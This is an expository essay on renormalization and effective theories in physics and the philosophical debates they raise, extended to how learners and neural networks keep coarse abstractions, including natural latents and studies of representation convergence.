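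The agreement is exact only in the limit as a system approaches its critical point. In the three-dimensional Ising class, the irrelevant coupling that shrinks most slowly has a growth exponent of about −0.83, so each tenfold increase in scale divides it by about 7. At 1 per cent from the critical temperature, the correlation length is roughly 18 atomic spacings, and about 9 per cent of that coupling remains at that scale. At 0.01 per cent, the length is about 330 spacings and less than 1 per cent remains. These figures are rough because they omit numerical factors that vary between materials, but they show why two fluids may still differ measurably when neither is very close to its critical point.

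### Viscosity as a summary of molecular detail

Ordinary fluids follow large-scale laws of this kind even away from a critical point. Most properties of a small region of fluid settle down after a few molecular collisions. Mass, momentum and energy can only move elsewhere, so they change slowly over large distances, which makes them natural variables for a large-scale theory. The corrections to this theory depend on the mean free path divided by the size of the flow, where the mean free path is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. In air this distance is about 70 nanometres, so the ratio is about one in a million for a pipe 7 centimetres wide.

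Molecules enter the resulting equations through a few parameters, including density and viscosity, a measure of a fluid's resistance to flow. For slow, steady flow through a round pipe, the volume that passes each second is

Q = π r⁴ ΔP / (8ηL)

where r is the pipe's radius, L its length, ΔP the pressure difference and η the viscosity. Water at room temperature is about 55 times as viscous as air. Two liquids with different molecules but the same viscosity pass through the pipe at the same rate, while a change in temperature that alters the viscosity of one liquid also alters its flow.

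When a fluid hardly compresses, the overall pattern of its flow depends on a single combination of the fluid's density and viscosity and the flow's speed and size. Air flows around an object in the same pattern as water does around one of the same size if the air moves about 15 times as fast. Engineers use this to test models in one fluid and predict what will happen in another.

The same holds for computer models with imaginary molecules. In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau showed that particles hopping and colliding on a triangular lattice can reproduce the equations of fluid flow. An earlier model on a square lattice could not, because it retained preferred directions at large scales. The rules had to conserve the right quantities and have enough symmetry, but the molecules did not have to be realistic.

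### Where small-scale detail still matters

The Higgs boson's mass is the standard example of a parameter that remains sensitive to small scales. The coefficient of the φ² term in the Higgs field's energy is relevant, so small changes to it at a high cutoff grow towards low energies. A particle with a mass M of 10¹⁶ GeV that couples to the Higgs with a strength of about one would contribute roughly M²/(16π²), or 6 × 10²⁹ GeV², to the square of the Higgs mass. The measured mass is 125 GeV, and its square is only about 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV². Other contributions would have to cancel this one to about 25 digits.

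The electron's mass avoids the problem because a symmetry makes the main corrections to it proportional to the mass itself. Not everyone regards the cancellation as a problem for the Higgs, since nobody can measure the separate contributions. The cancellation also does not make low-energy predictions unreliable, because physicists can measure the Higgs mass and use it without knowing what produced its value. But they cannot explain that value with a theory that is insensitive to small-scale physics.

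A coupling can also shrink to zero and still matter, if the observable depends on dividing by it. Physicists call such a coupling dangerously irrelevant. In a simple model of a magnet, the energy for magnetization m is

½rm² + um⁴

where r is negative below the critical temperature. The minimum is at m² = −r/(4u), so the magnetization would become infinite if u were zero. In more than four dimensions, u is irrelevant and falls towards zero under coarse-graining, but one cannot simply omit it. In five dimensions, a calculation that ignores u predicts that the magnetization disappears with an exponent of 3/4. The correct exponent is 1/2.

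Chaos makes small differences grow over time. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards the whole-number part. If two starting numbers differ by 10⁻¹², their difference becomes comparable to the whole range after about 40 steps. Predicting the outcome therefore requires very precise information about the start, even though the rule is completely known. But most starting points give the same long-run frequencies, so averages may be predictable when individual histories are not.

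In turbulence, small errors also spread to larger scales. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit weather forecasts however fine the measurements are. In a common model of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over grows as the two-thirds power of its size. Suppose an error takes one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. The total time is then at most 2.7 times the turnover time of the largest eddies, however small the eddies in which the error began. The equations of fluid flow remain accurate, but a forecaster cannot calculate which of their solutions the atmosphere will follow.

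Some theories connect short and long distances directly. In noncommutative field theories, which physicists study partly as models of space at very small scales, fixing a position more precisely in one direction makes it less precise in another. Squeezing a disturbance to a thousandth of the theory's natural length in one direction spreads it over at least a thousand such lengths in the other. Removing high-energy waves can create new effects at long distances, so the usual separation of scales fails.

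A more familiar case is a crack in a metal plate, which concentrates stress at its tip by a factor of about 2√(a/r), where a is the crack's length and r is the tip's radius. For a one-centimetre crack with a tip one nanometre in radius, the factor is about 6,000. Whether the whole plate breaks may therefore depend on atomic bonds in a tiny region, which an average over the plate would miss.

Engineers build computers to ignore some details and amplify others. A circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and each component restores the voltage to the right level, so small fluctuations do not accumulate. But flipping one bit can change which instructions a program runs next, or change a number by a large amount. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, an electronic voting system gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2¹², which a single flipped bit could add.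 Investigators found no fault in the software and suspected a flipped bit. Averaging the computer's memory over blocks would have hidden the error. A useful coarse description of a computer has to keep the logical value of each important bit, but it can ignore most of what the electrons do.

### What the insensitivity explains

Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether such cases count against reductionism, the view that the laws of a system's parts ultimately explain the behaviour of the whole. *The Theory of Everything* (2000), by Robert Laughlin and David Pines, argues that they do. Physicists know the equations for electrons and atomic nuclei but cannot solve them exactly for more than a handful of particles. Some large-scale properties are nevertheless exact and reliable. In the quantum Hall effect, for example, electrical resistance takes the same precisely fixed values in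 samples with different impurities. Laughlin and Pines call such states of matter protectorates, because general organizing principles, not microscopic details, determine their low-energy properties.

This insensitivity makes it impossible to infer the microscopic equations from the protected property alone. The equations can still help explain the property, since they determine whether the material has the required organization. Nor does the difficulty of a calculation mean that there is no explanation.

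In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Robert Batterman argues that even if someone could derive the behaviour of carbon dioxide and of water from their molecules, the two separate derivations would not explain why their critical exponents agree. Renormalization explains the agreement by showing that the differences between the molecules do not affect the exponents. Batterman also emphasizes that this explanation treats the systems as infinitely large, because a finite system has no perfectly sharp phase transition, and he doubts that this idealization is merely a convenience.

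The infinite limit is less troubling if a large finite system comes close enough to it. In a sample one centimetre across, the edges matter only once the correlation length reaches tens of millions of atomic spacings. With the Ising exponents, this happens only within about one part in a trillion of the critical temperature. The limit is then an approximation with an error we can estimate, but this does not answer Batterman's point about what two separate derivations would leave unexplained.

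Alexander Franklin accepted much of that point in *Universality Reduced* (2019) but rejected the conclusion that the explanation is irreducible. The renormalization argument assumes that critical systems look the same at different scales. Franklin argued that physicists can explain why in lower-level terms, but should still keep the higher-level explanation because it identifies what the different systems have in common. This seems the better account of the fluids and magnets. Their dimension, symmetry and range of interaction are facts about their parts, and renormalization shows why these facts are enough to determine the exponents.

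Jonathan Bain has argued that physicists construct effective theories using approximations and informal reasoning, so these theories cannot be strictly deduced from those at higher energies. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) replies that novel behaviour at one level is compatible with reduction to another, and that effective field theories do not change this. Matching supports this reply when physicists know both theories, because they can calculate the coefficients and estimate the error. When the finer theory is unknown, nobody can yet demonstrate the reduction.

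A large-scale theory may be insensitive to changes in the state of the small parts, or to changes in the laws they obey. Franklin argued in *Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?* (2020) that effective theories work because of the first kind of insensitivity. The Higgs mass, for example, could change greatly if the laws at high energy changed, but physicists can still make low-energy predictions from its measured value.

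### Whether effective entities are real

Philosophers disagree about whether to believe in the things an effective theory describes, since the theory works only below a cutoff. Some had concluded that such theories were unfit for interpretation and that one should wait for an exact theory. Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues instead that the way physicists use effective theories supports a more careful realism, which limits its claims to the scales where the theory works. Fraser (2018) suggests that renormalization can help identify the parts of current theories that will survive in later ones, because their role at large scales does not depend on the unknown details.

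Fermi's theory shows both the appeal and the limits of this view. Carey and colleagues note that the Fermi constant and the low-energy description built on it have remained useful for decades. But the idea that four particles meet at a single point turned out not to be literally true, because a W boson passes between them. A careful realist in the 1930s could have believed in the strength of the interaction at low energies while leaving open what happens at shorter distances.

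Laura Ruetsche doubts that renormalization can justify such confidence in advance. Physicists show that many high-energy theories lead to similar low-energy ones, but only within the set of theories they choose to compare. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) reports her point that the true high-energy theory may not be a quantum field theory, in which case it lies outside that set. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022), she argues that the realist strategy moves the sceptical worry up a level without removing it.

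A realist can reply that some claims can be defended even if the true theory is not in the set. Measurements support Fermi's theory at low energies whatever the underlying theory is, and any successor has to reproduce those measurements. This defends the theory's predictions and perhaps some of its structure, but it does not show which of its entities later theories will keep. *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023) considers models that have many parameters but are sensitive to only a few combinations of them, and argues that their success also supports only a minimal realism.

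In *A Problem of Scale*, Ruetsche also questions the standard explanation of why renormalizable theories are so useful. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski showed that, for theories close enough to one without interactions, the flow to low energies suppresses the non-renormalizable terms. Ruetsche traces this suppression to multiplying each coupling by a power of the moving cutoff to remove its units. Using a fixed cutoff instead would remove the suppression from the coupling. She adds that the usual rescaling step extends a low-energy theory to energies where nobody intends to use it, in order to compare it with a high-energy one.

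However, the choice of units cannot remove the suppression from measurable predictions. In Fermi's theory, G_F can stay fixed while the energy falls, but the strength of the process still depends on G_F E². Halving the energy divides this product by four under either convention. Ruetsche is right that a change in how one writes a coupling should not serve as the explanation, but the way the strength of the process depends on energy can.

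Her last objection is that the explanation implies low-energy theories should be renormalizable, but Fermi's theory is not. The answer is that the flow makes non-renormalizable effects small, not zero. They are negligible beside larger effects of the same kind, but muon decay is observable because no larger effect masks it.

Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, accepts that effective theories can guide realists in many parts of physics, but regards infinite idealizations as a continuing challenge. For him, the defining feature of an effective theory is that its structure contains limits on where it can succeed. Fermi's theory has such a limit, which can be found without knowing about the W boson. The product G_F E² reaches one at about 290 GeV, so the expansion in powers of energy must fail by roughly that point, and the W boson appears well below it, at 80 GeV.

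## Which abstractions a learner with more data and compute would keep

When physicists replaced Fermi's theory with the Standard Model, they kept the Fermi constant for low-energy work and added a tiny correction for the W boson. A similar pattern might hold for any learner, meaning anything that builds a predictive model from observations, whether a scientist or a neural network. Suppose that fine details have a typical size a and that the learner predicts observables at a much larger scale L. The argument has three premises:

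1. Fine detail changes the coarse observables only through small corrections, whose sizes are successive powers of a/L.
2. A learner with more data and compute can resolve smaller corrections than a weaker one can.
3. The stronger learner still has to predict the same coarse observables.

If all three premises hold, the stronger learner should keep the coarse variables and add the corrections in a fixed order from largest to smallest. This describes much of physics well. But the first and third premises fail in some domains, and even where they hold, two learners can make the same predictions with different variables.

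### How much data each correction takes

A simplified calculation shows how slowly the corrections arrive. Suppose a correction shifts an observable by (a/L)^k, and each observation has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging n observations reduces the noise to 1/√n, so to detect the correction the learner needs about

n ≈ (L/a)^(2k)

| k | Correction if a/L = 0.01 | Observations needed | Correction if a/L = 0.5 | Observations needed |
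|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | 0.25 | 16 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 0.13 | 64 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 0.06 | 256 |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that every correction has a coefficient of about one and that the noise averages out completely.

When a/L is 0.01, a learner with 10⁸ observations can just detect the second correction. Even a thousand times as much data would reveal no further corrections, so the coarse description would seem complete. Observing at a smaller scale helps far more than repeating the same measurement. If the learner makes L ten times smaller, detecting the fourth correction takes 10⁸ observations instead of 10¹⁶.

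Even a detectable correction may not be worth learning. Including a shift of 10⁻⁴ improves the average log-probability of an observation by only 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, so a learner with limited capacity would usually gain more by modelling something else.

Compute involves a similar trade-off. In three dimensions, a simulation with a grid 100 times finer has a million times as many cells and usually needs at least 100 times as many time steps, so it takes at least 10⁸ times as much computation. If the leading correction has k = 2, the coarse prediction improves by one part in 10,000. Even a learner that knows the fine-scale laws therefore has a reason to calculate with coarse variables. That reason weakens as more compute becomes available, and it would disappear with unlimited compute and a complete record of the fine details.

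### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Most models have many parameters, and several may affect the same observable. Fisher information extends the calculation to such models. If a parameter changes by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½Iδ², where I is the Fisher information in one observation. From n observations, a learner can determine the parameter to within about 1/√(nI), so a parameter with a hundredth of the information takes 100 times as much data to estimate with the same precision.

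With several parameters, I becomes a matrix. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters that a learner can estimate independently, and each eigenvalue is the information about the corresponding combination. Researchers call a combination stiff if its eigenvalue is large and sloppy if its eigenvalue is small. The important combinations generally differ from the parameters the modeller wrote down, as *Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018) explains for a biological model.

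*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) calculates how coarse-graining changes these eigenvalues. Its first example is a row of sites on which particles hop at random. At each time step a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites in either direction, with one parameter for each of the seven possibilities. All the particles start at one site, and the observer later counts how many are at each site. After a single step, each count gives one parameter directly, so all seven are equally easy to measure.

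After many steps, the counts depend mainly on a few combinations. The information about combination number n is roughly proportional to

t² (N² / Dt)^(n + ½)

where t is the number of steps, N is the longest hop and D is the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread.

| n | What the combination describes | Data needed if the observer waits ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Creation or loss of particles | 32 times less |
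| 1 | Drift in one direction | 3.2 times less |
| 2 | Rate of spreading | 3.2 times more |
| 3 | Asymmetry of the distribution | 32 times more |
| 4 | Weight of its tails | 320 times more |

Each combination takes Dt/N² times as much data as the one above it. That factor is the square of the ratio between the distance the particles typically spread and the length of a hop, which is (L/a)² in the illustration. The standard diffusion equation contains terms for only the first three combinations. Machta and colleagues explain that particles moving at random always spread, so the third combination is never zero and always outweighs the later ones. Measuring diffusion in water therefore reveals nothing useful about the bond angle of a water molecule, and anyone who has measured the diffusion rate can predict the diffusion without knowing the bond angle.

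Their second example is a 64-by-64 Ising lattice at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. When every spin was visible, two combinations, corresponding to temperature and magnetic field, were much easier to measure than the rest, which formed a cluster. Machta and colleagues then hid more and more of the spins. The information about temperature and field hardly fell. For an irrelevant coupling with growth exponent y, each doubling of the distance between visible spins multiplied the information by

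2^(2y − 2)

If y is −2, the information falls by a factor of 64. A factor of 4 comes from having a quarter as many spins. The remaining factor of 16 is the loss per visible spin, which equals 2^(2k) with k = 2. The exponent k in the illustration is therefore −y, where y is the growth exponent of an irrelevant coupling, so a coupling that shrinks quickly under coarse-graining also takes much more data to measure at large scales.

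By Machta and colleagues' formula, a relevant coupling with y between 0 and 1 in two dimensions would lose information, because the number of spins falls faster than the information per spin grows. This is an exception to their statement that the relevant couplings are exactly those whose information does not shrink, although the Ising model has no such coupling.

A neural network and models of radioactive decay and cell signalling have similar spectra. Their eigenvalues are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale over ten or more powers of ten, so the sloppiest parameter combinations take at least 10¹⁰ times as much data to estimate equally precisely as the stiffest. Many fields have no clear gap between a microscopic scale and the scale of observation, and Machta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in those fields cannot coarse-grain models as systematically as physicists do.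 A model can therefore be sloppy without a separation of scales. Its spectrum then ranks parameter combinations for one set of measurements, and the ranking may not hold for another.

### Why limited data favour simpler models

Statisticians often prefer simple models because complicated ones can fit noise. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, reach simple models for a different reason, by maximizing what a learner can learn from limited data. They choose the prior, the probabilities a learner assigns to parameter values before seeing data, to maximize the mutual information between the parameters and the data the learner expects to collect.

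For a single toss of a coin with unknown bias, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. One toss can distinguish only two possibilities, so including intermediate biases would reduce how much the learner can find out. With more tosses, intermediate biases become worth including.

A radioactive source containing equal amounts of two isotopes shows how a learner adds parameters as its data improve. The learner doesn't know the decay rates and measures the total radiation at two times. With very noisy data, the best prior includes only sources that never decay and sources that decay immediately. With less noise, it adds sources whose two isotopes decay at the same rate, a one-parameter model. It gives substantial weight to sources with two different rates only when the data are much better, and even then the single rate remains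 a good summary, which the second parameter refines. Mattingly and colleagues estimate that going from one useful parameter to two takes about 50 times as many repetitions, perhaps the difference between a week's data and a year's.

They add that in realistic models, centuries of the same measurements might not determine some parameters. Measuring those parameters requires a different kind of experiment, which may justify a different effective theory.

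More data of the same kind can still change which parameters matter. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta (2023) measure distances between parameter values in units of what one experiment can distinguish. Repeating the experiment M times multiplies every distance by √M, so enough repetitions make every parameter with any effect distinguishable. A parameter that is irrelevant in this sense just has too small an effect to detect with the available data, whereas the growth exponent y of a coupling does not depend on the amount of data.

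In practice the distinction may not matter much. Abbott and Machta find that the data needed to resolve every parameter typically grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and the experiment might have to run for longer than the age of the universe. In a model of radioactive decay, the best prior let a learner extract almost the same information from the data whether there were four decay rates or 26.

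These results describe how a statistician should set up an analysis. Neural networks do not calculate such priors, so the results give a reason to expect simple effective models but do not prove that training finds them.

### The amount of data as a cutoff

Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, turn the same idea into a form of renormalization. A Bayesian learner starts with many candidate models and revises their probabilities as observations arrive. After T observations, the plausible values of a parameter with Fisher information I form a bell curve with variance

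1 / (T I)

Removing observations widens the curve, and models that could be told apart no longer can be. The parameters with the least information become useless first. Berman and colleagues show that removing data obeys the same type of diffusion equation as an exact RG flow. The amount of data sets the cutoff, so the method also works where no length or energy is available to set it. Learning runs the flow in reverse and restores finer distinctions as data accumulate. Their work builds on *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (2022), which shows how to translate between RG flow and statistical inference. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) applies the same idea to training neural networks.

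This is the most direct formal version of the retention argument, because a learner given more data keeps its stiff parameters and gradually determines the sloppy ones. But the theory assumes a fixed set of candidate models that includes the true one. Since the learner can only refine parameter values within that set, the theory cannot show how often a learner would need to invent a new kind of variable.

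Berman and colleagues tested the ranking on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their network compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 20 numbers, using 15,680 weights. After training, they deleted the weights with the least Fisher information. Reconstruction barely worsened even after they had deleted more than half of the weights. Up to a threshold, this method worked better than deleting weights at random or deleting the smallest weights. Beyond it, deleting the smallest weights worked better.

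The experiment varied the number of weights, not the amount of data, so it did not test whether the amount of data sets the cutoff. The ranking also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling all the weights leading into one of the 20 compressed values and halving the weights leading out of it does not change what the network computes, but it reduces the Fisher information of each incoming weight to a quarter. Berman and colleagues describe the connections as largely conceptual so far. In a real network, data are only one of the limits on resolution, and Greenspan and colleagues attribute the cutoff to the dataset, the architecture and the training procedure together.

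### Keeping, refining, replacing and re-expressing

A learner that improves can treat an existing abstraction in several ways, and the retention argument supports only some of them.

| Change | What happens to the abstraction | Physical case |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping | The learner uses the same variable for the same purpose | The temperature of a gas at equilibrium |
| Refining | The learner keeps the variable and adds corrections | Newtonian gravity as a limit of general relativity |
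| Replacing | The learner adopts a different coarse variable | Cooper pairs instead of single electrons in a superconductor |
| Re-expressing | The learner makes the same predictions with other variables | The two sets of spins that describe an Ising magnet |

General relativity corrects Newton's predictions for a planet by roughly the square of the ratio of its speed to the speed of light, which for Mercury is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The effect is detectable because it accumulates. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and relativity adds 43 arcseconds per century to the rotation that Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity refined Newton's theory as a tool for prediction, and engineers still use his equations for most purposes. But it replaced his explanation by attributing gravity to the curvature of spacetime instead of a force.

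Superconductors are a harder case for the retention argument. At ordinary temperatures, physicists can explain much of a metal's behaviour by treating its electrons as nearly independent. Vibrations of the atoms cause a weak attraction between electrons, which at first looks like one more small correction. However, as one coarse-grains towards lower energies E, the strength of the attraction changes as

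g(E) = g / (1 − g ln(E₀/E))

where E₀ is the energy of the vibrations and g is the strength at that energy. The attraction is marginal in the linear approximation, but the more exact calculation shows that it grows. With g = 0.2, the formula diverges when E is about 1/150 of E₀. If the vibrations correspond to a temperature of 300 kelvin, this happens at about 2 kelvin. Near that temperature, electrons form Cooper pairs, which carry current without resistance.

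Mattingly and colleagues give Cooper pairs as an example of variables that do not exist in the microscopic theory but describe the system simply at the scale of observation. A learner could not reach them by adding corrections to independent electrons in powers of the coupling g, because the binding energy is proportional to e^(−1/g) and every term in its expansion in powers of g is zero. The order of corrections is therefore reliable only if they are irrelevant in the renormalization sense, meaning that they shrink under coarse-graining. An effect that is small at one scale but grows under coarse-graining can change which variables the learner needs. Any number of measurements at 20 kelvin might show only a minor correction, while a few at 1 kelvin would reveal the superconductor.

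People can also overlook a better coarse description for a long time. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, but physicists did not explain it in terms of electron pairs until 1957. Before then, Fritz London had predicted that a superconducting ring would trap magnetic flux in multiples of h/e, where h is Planck's constant and e is the electron's charge. Experiments in 1961 found multiples of h/2e, as expected if electrons move in pairs. Renormalization can rank proposed variables, but it does not show that the list is complete. A stronger learner might therefore replace a human abstraction even in a domain that separates scales well.

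### When the learner's task changes

The third premise is that the learner keeps predicting the same observables. A more capable learner may predict or control things at finer scales, and it then needs other variables. Predicting a single step of the hopping particles, for example, requires all seven parameters. Machta and colleagues point out that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time would show no hierarchy, and that an Ising model with only nearest-neighbour couplings describes even a ferromagnet poorly if every microscopic spin is observable.

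A new task usually adds variables without making the old ones useless. An engineer who uses a molecular model to design a better lubricant can still use viscosity to calculate the flow in a pipe, so the argument for keeping viscosity holds for that calculation.

A learner with more data and compute is less certain to keep an abstraction that depends on the interests of the people who use it. For example, a weed is a plant that a gardener does not want. A learner could predict the growth of every plant in a garden without that category, but it would need something similar to predict which plants the gardener will pull up. It could not learn this from more data about plants alone.

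### Domains without a gap between scales

If a/L is 0.5, a learner can detect all four corrections in the illustration with a few hundred observations, so the coarse description is enough only briefly. The order of the corrections is also easy to change, since a coefficient of 4 would make the fourth as large as the second. With a/L = 0.01, this would take a coefficient of 10,000. Renormalization offers no guarantee when a/L is as large as 0.5, or when fine detail directly controls a large-scale outcome, as with cracks and flipped bits.

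Abbott and Machta consider two enzyme reactions. The first has three rate constants, and biochemists have useful approximations for it that treat some of the rates as infinite or equal. The second has eight rate constants, and several of its processes can happen at comparable speeds. For this second reaction, the best prior for limited data spreads its weight over at least five one-parameter simplifications, none of which is a good description by itself. Two learners that started from different simplifications might have little in common and would need different corrections. More data could make both predict the reaction well, but they would have no shared coarse model to keep.

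### Same predictions, different variables

Different renormalization schemes can give the same large-scale predictions from different coarse variables. Decimation and the majority rule can each replace every pair of spins in a long Ising row with a single spin. At J = 1, they give different results for about 6 per cent of the pairs. The two coarse-grained rows still have the same correlation length, so a learner could use either to find how quickly correlations fade with distance.

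Exact RG flows also involve a choice. Physicists can suppress short waves in different ways, and Berman and colleagues note that each way, or scheme, gives a different flow equation. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect neural networks to have a single canonical scheme either, but they think some schemes may converge on similar effective descriptions, as often happens in physics. In physics, the scheme affects the values of the block spins and most couplings, but not the measurable predictions.

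The two-dimensional Ising model has a more striking ambiguity, which Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier discovered in 1941. One can write its partition function as a sum over patterns of closed loops on the lattice, in which each unit of length contributes a factor of tanh J. One can also describe a magnet by the borders between its regions of up and down spins. These borders form closed loops too, and if the coupling is J*, each unit of length contributes e^(−2J*). The two sums are the same, apart from a known factor, if

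tanh J = e^(−2J*)

For J = 0.3, this gives J* = 0.62. The first magnet is disordered and the second is ordered, yet one can calculate all the thermodynamic properties of either from the other. The two couplings are equal only at the critical point, 0.44.

The second set of spins, the dual spins, sits at the centres of the lattice's squares. Finding the correlation between two dual spins from the original model requires reversing the sign of the couplings along a whole line between them and calculating how the partition function changes. A dual spin therefore does not summarize the original spins around it, since a simple local variable in one description is spread out in the other.

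A learner that measured only the magnet's heat capacity would have no evidence for choosing one set of spins over the other. If it could measure individual spins, it would have a good reason to use the original ones. The choice of observables therefore helps determine which variables a learner needs and how accurate it must be, but predictive success alone may not single out one set of variables.

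### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that learners will converge much more than this ambiguity suggests. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes his natural abstraction hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some summaries of the world capture the information relevant for prediction with relatively few variables, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on them. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research programme, distinguishes this claim from Wentworth's redundant information hypothesis, a mathematical account of which abstractions are natural.

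*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one learner's variables must be recoverable from another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, predict the same probabilities for two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observables with their own hidden variable, called a latent. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that one can determine it from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

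The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is information they share, and Bob's latent must contain all the information they share. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observable determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

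Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the molecular states of two well-separated regions. Both regions have the same temperature, and once we know it, the details of one region give no further information about the other. In a gas of single atoms, the kinetic energy of 100 atoms determines the temperature only to within about 8 per cent, but that of 10¹⁸ atoms determines it to better than one part in a billion. The theorem allows for such errors, because if mediation and redundancy hold approximately, Bob's latent approximately determines Alice's.

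This strongly supports keeping temperature, but natural latents do not always exist. An exact one must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and the observables must be independent once its value is known. Two neighbouring spins in an Ising row have no such latent, because they are correlated but any combination of values can occur. In a large ordered magnet, the overall direction of magnetization comes close, since any two large, distant blocks are almost always magnetized in the same direction. It does not come close at the critical point, where blocks are only partly correlated and the correlation stays the same if one enlarges both the blocks and the distance between them. The block spins in the standard example of universality are therefore not redundant enough to be natural latents.

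The assumption that Alice and Bob agree also fits poorly with a learner that improves, because if Bob has more data, he will usually correct some of Alice's predictions. The theorem requires agreement only on the chosen observables, and its conclusion should hold approximately where the corrections are tiny. But it allows for errors only in mediation and redundancy, and assumes that the predictions match exactly. The learners must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, since a different division can have a different natural latent or none. *Abstractions are not Natural* cites another post that similarly argues that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

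*Natural Abstractions* criticizes the programme's progress, its methods and its relevance to alignment. Part of the difficulty is that the theorem proves less than the broad hypothesis claims. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence for the hypothesis, such as children learning a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already identified most of what the word could refer to. But children all have human brains and share much of their experience, so this is weaker evidence about other kinds of learners.

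The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Bob has a separate variable for temperature, only that his latent contains the information needed to calculate it. His latent could be the complete molecular state of one region of the gas, and he would satisfy the theorem even if he never calculated the temperature from it. A learner with enough compute to work directly with the molecules might have little use for temperature as a summary.

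## What larger trained models show, and whether fine detail can be ignored

The theorem on natural latents concerns idealized learners, but researchers can also study trained networks by checking whether more capable ones represent the same inputs more similarly. If capable learners keep the same coarse variables, their representations should agree at least on coarse structure. The evidence so far roughly supports agreement at that level. It doesn't show that the remaining detail can be safely ignored, because small details can change what a network does.

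### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when one network handles pictures and another handles text. It proposes that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms. The claim resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it is based on measured similarity between existing models.

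The main measurement uses pictures with captions. For each picture, one finds the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, one finds the k captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, averaged over all the pairs:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and k = 10, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, which means their lists of ten typically share one or two items. Because this score is low, the case for convergence depends on the score rising with capability.

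*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects on conceptual grounds that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. The retention argument does not need this part of the hypothesis, because it only requires learners to agree with one another.

### Why the choice of measure matters

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. One is width. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. If both models output independent random numbers, with d units and n inputs, a short calculation gives a CKA score of about

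d / (n + d)

The score is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many, although the models have nothing in common. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models provide more chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then repeating the whole analysis many times. They count as similarity only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models and calculated how closely each measure followed the language models' capability.

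| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points fits over the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement or even on the distances between neighbours. They say the global trend "largely disappears", which is somewhat strong for correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. But the contrast with shared neighbours is clear, and they found the same contrast when they compared video models with text models.

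*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, argues that this comparison mixes two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The study therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items by the shortest possible network of links (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links two models share. This score also rose with capability after correction, and its rank correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairings was 0.968.

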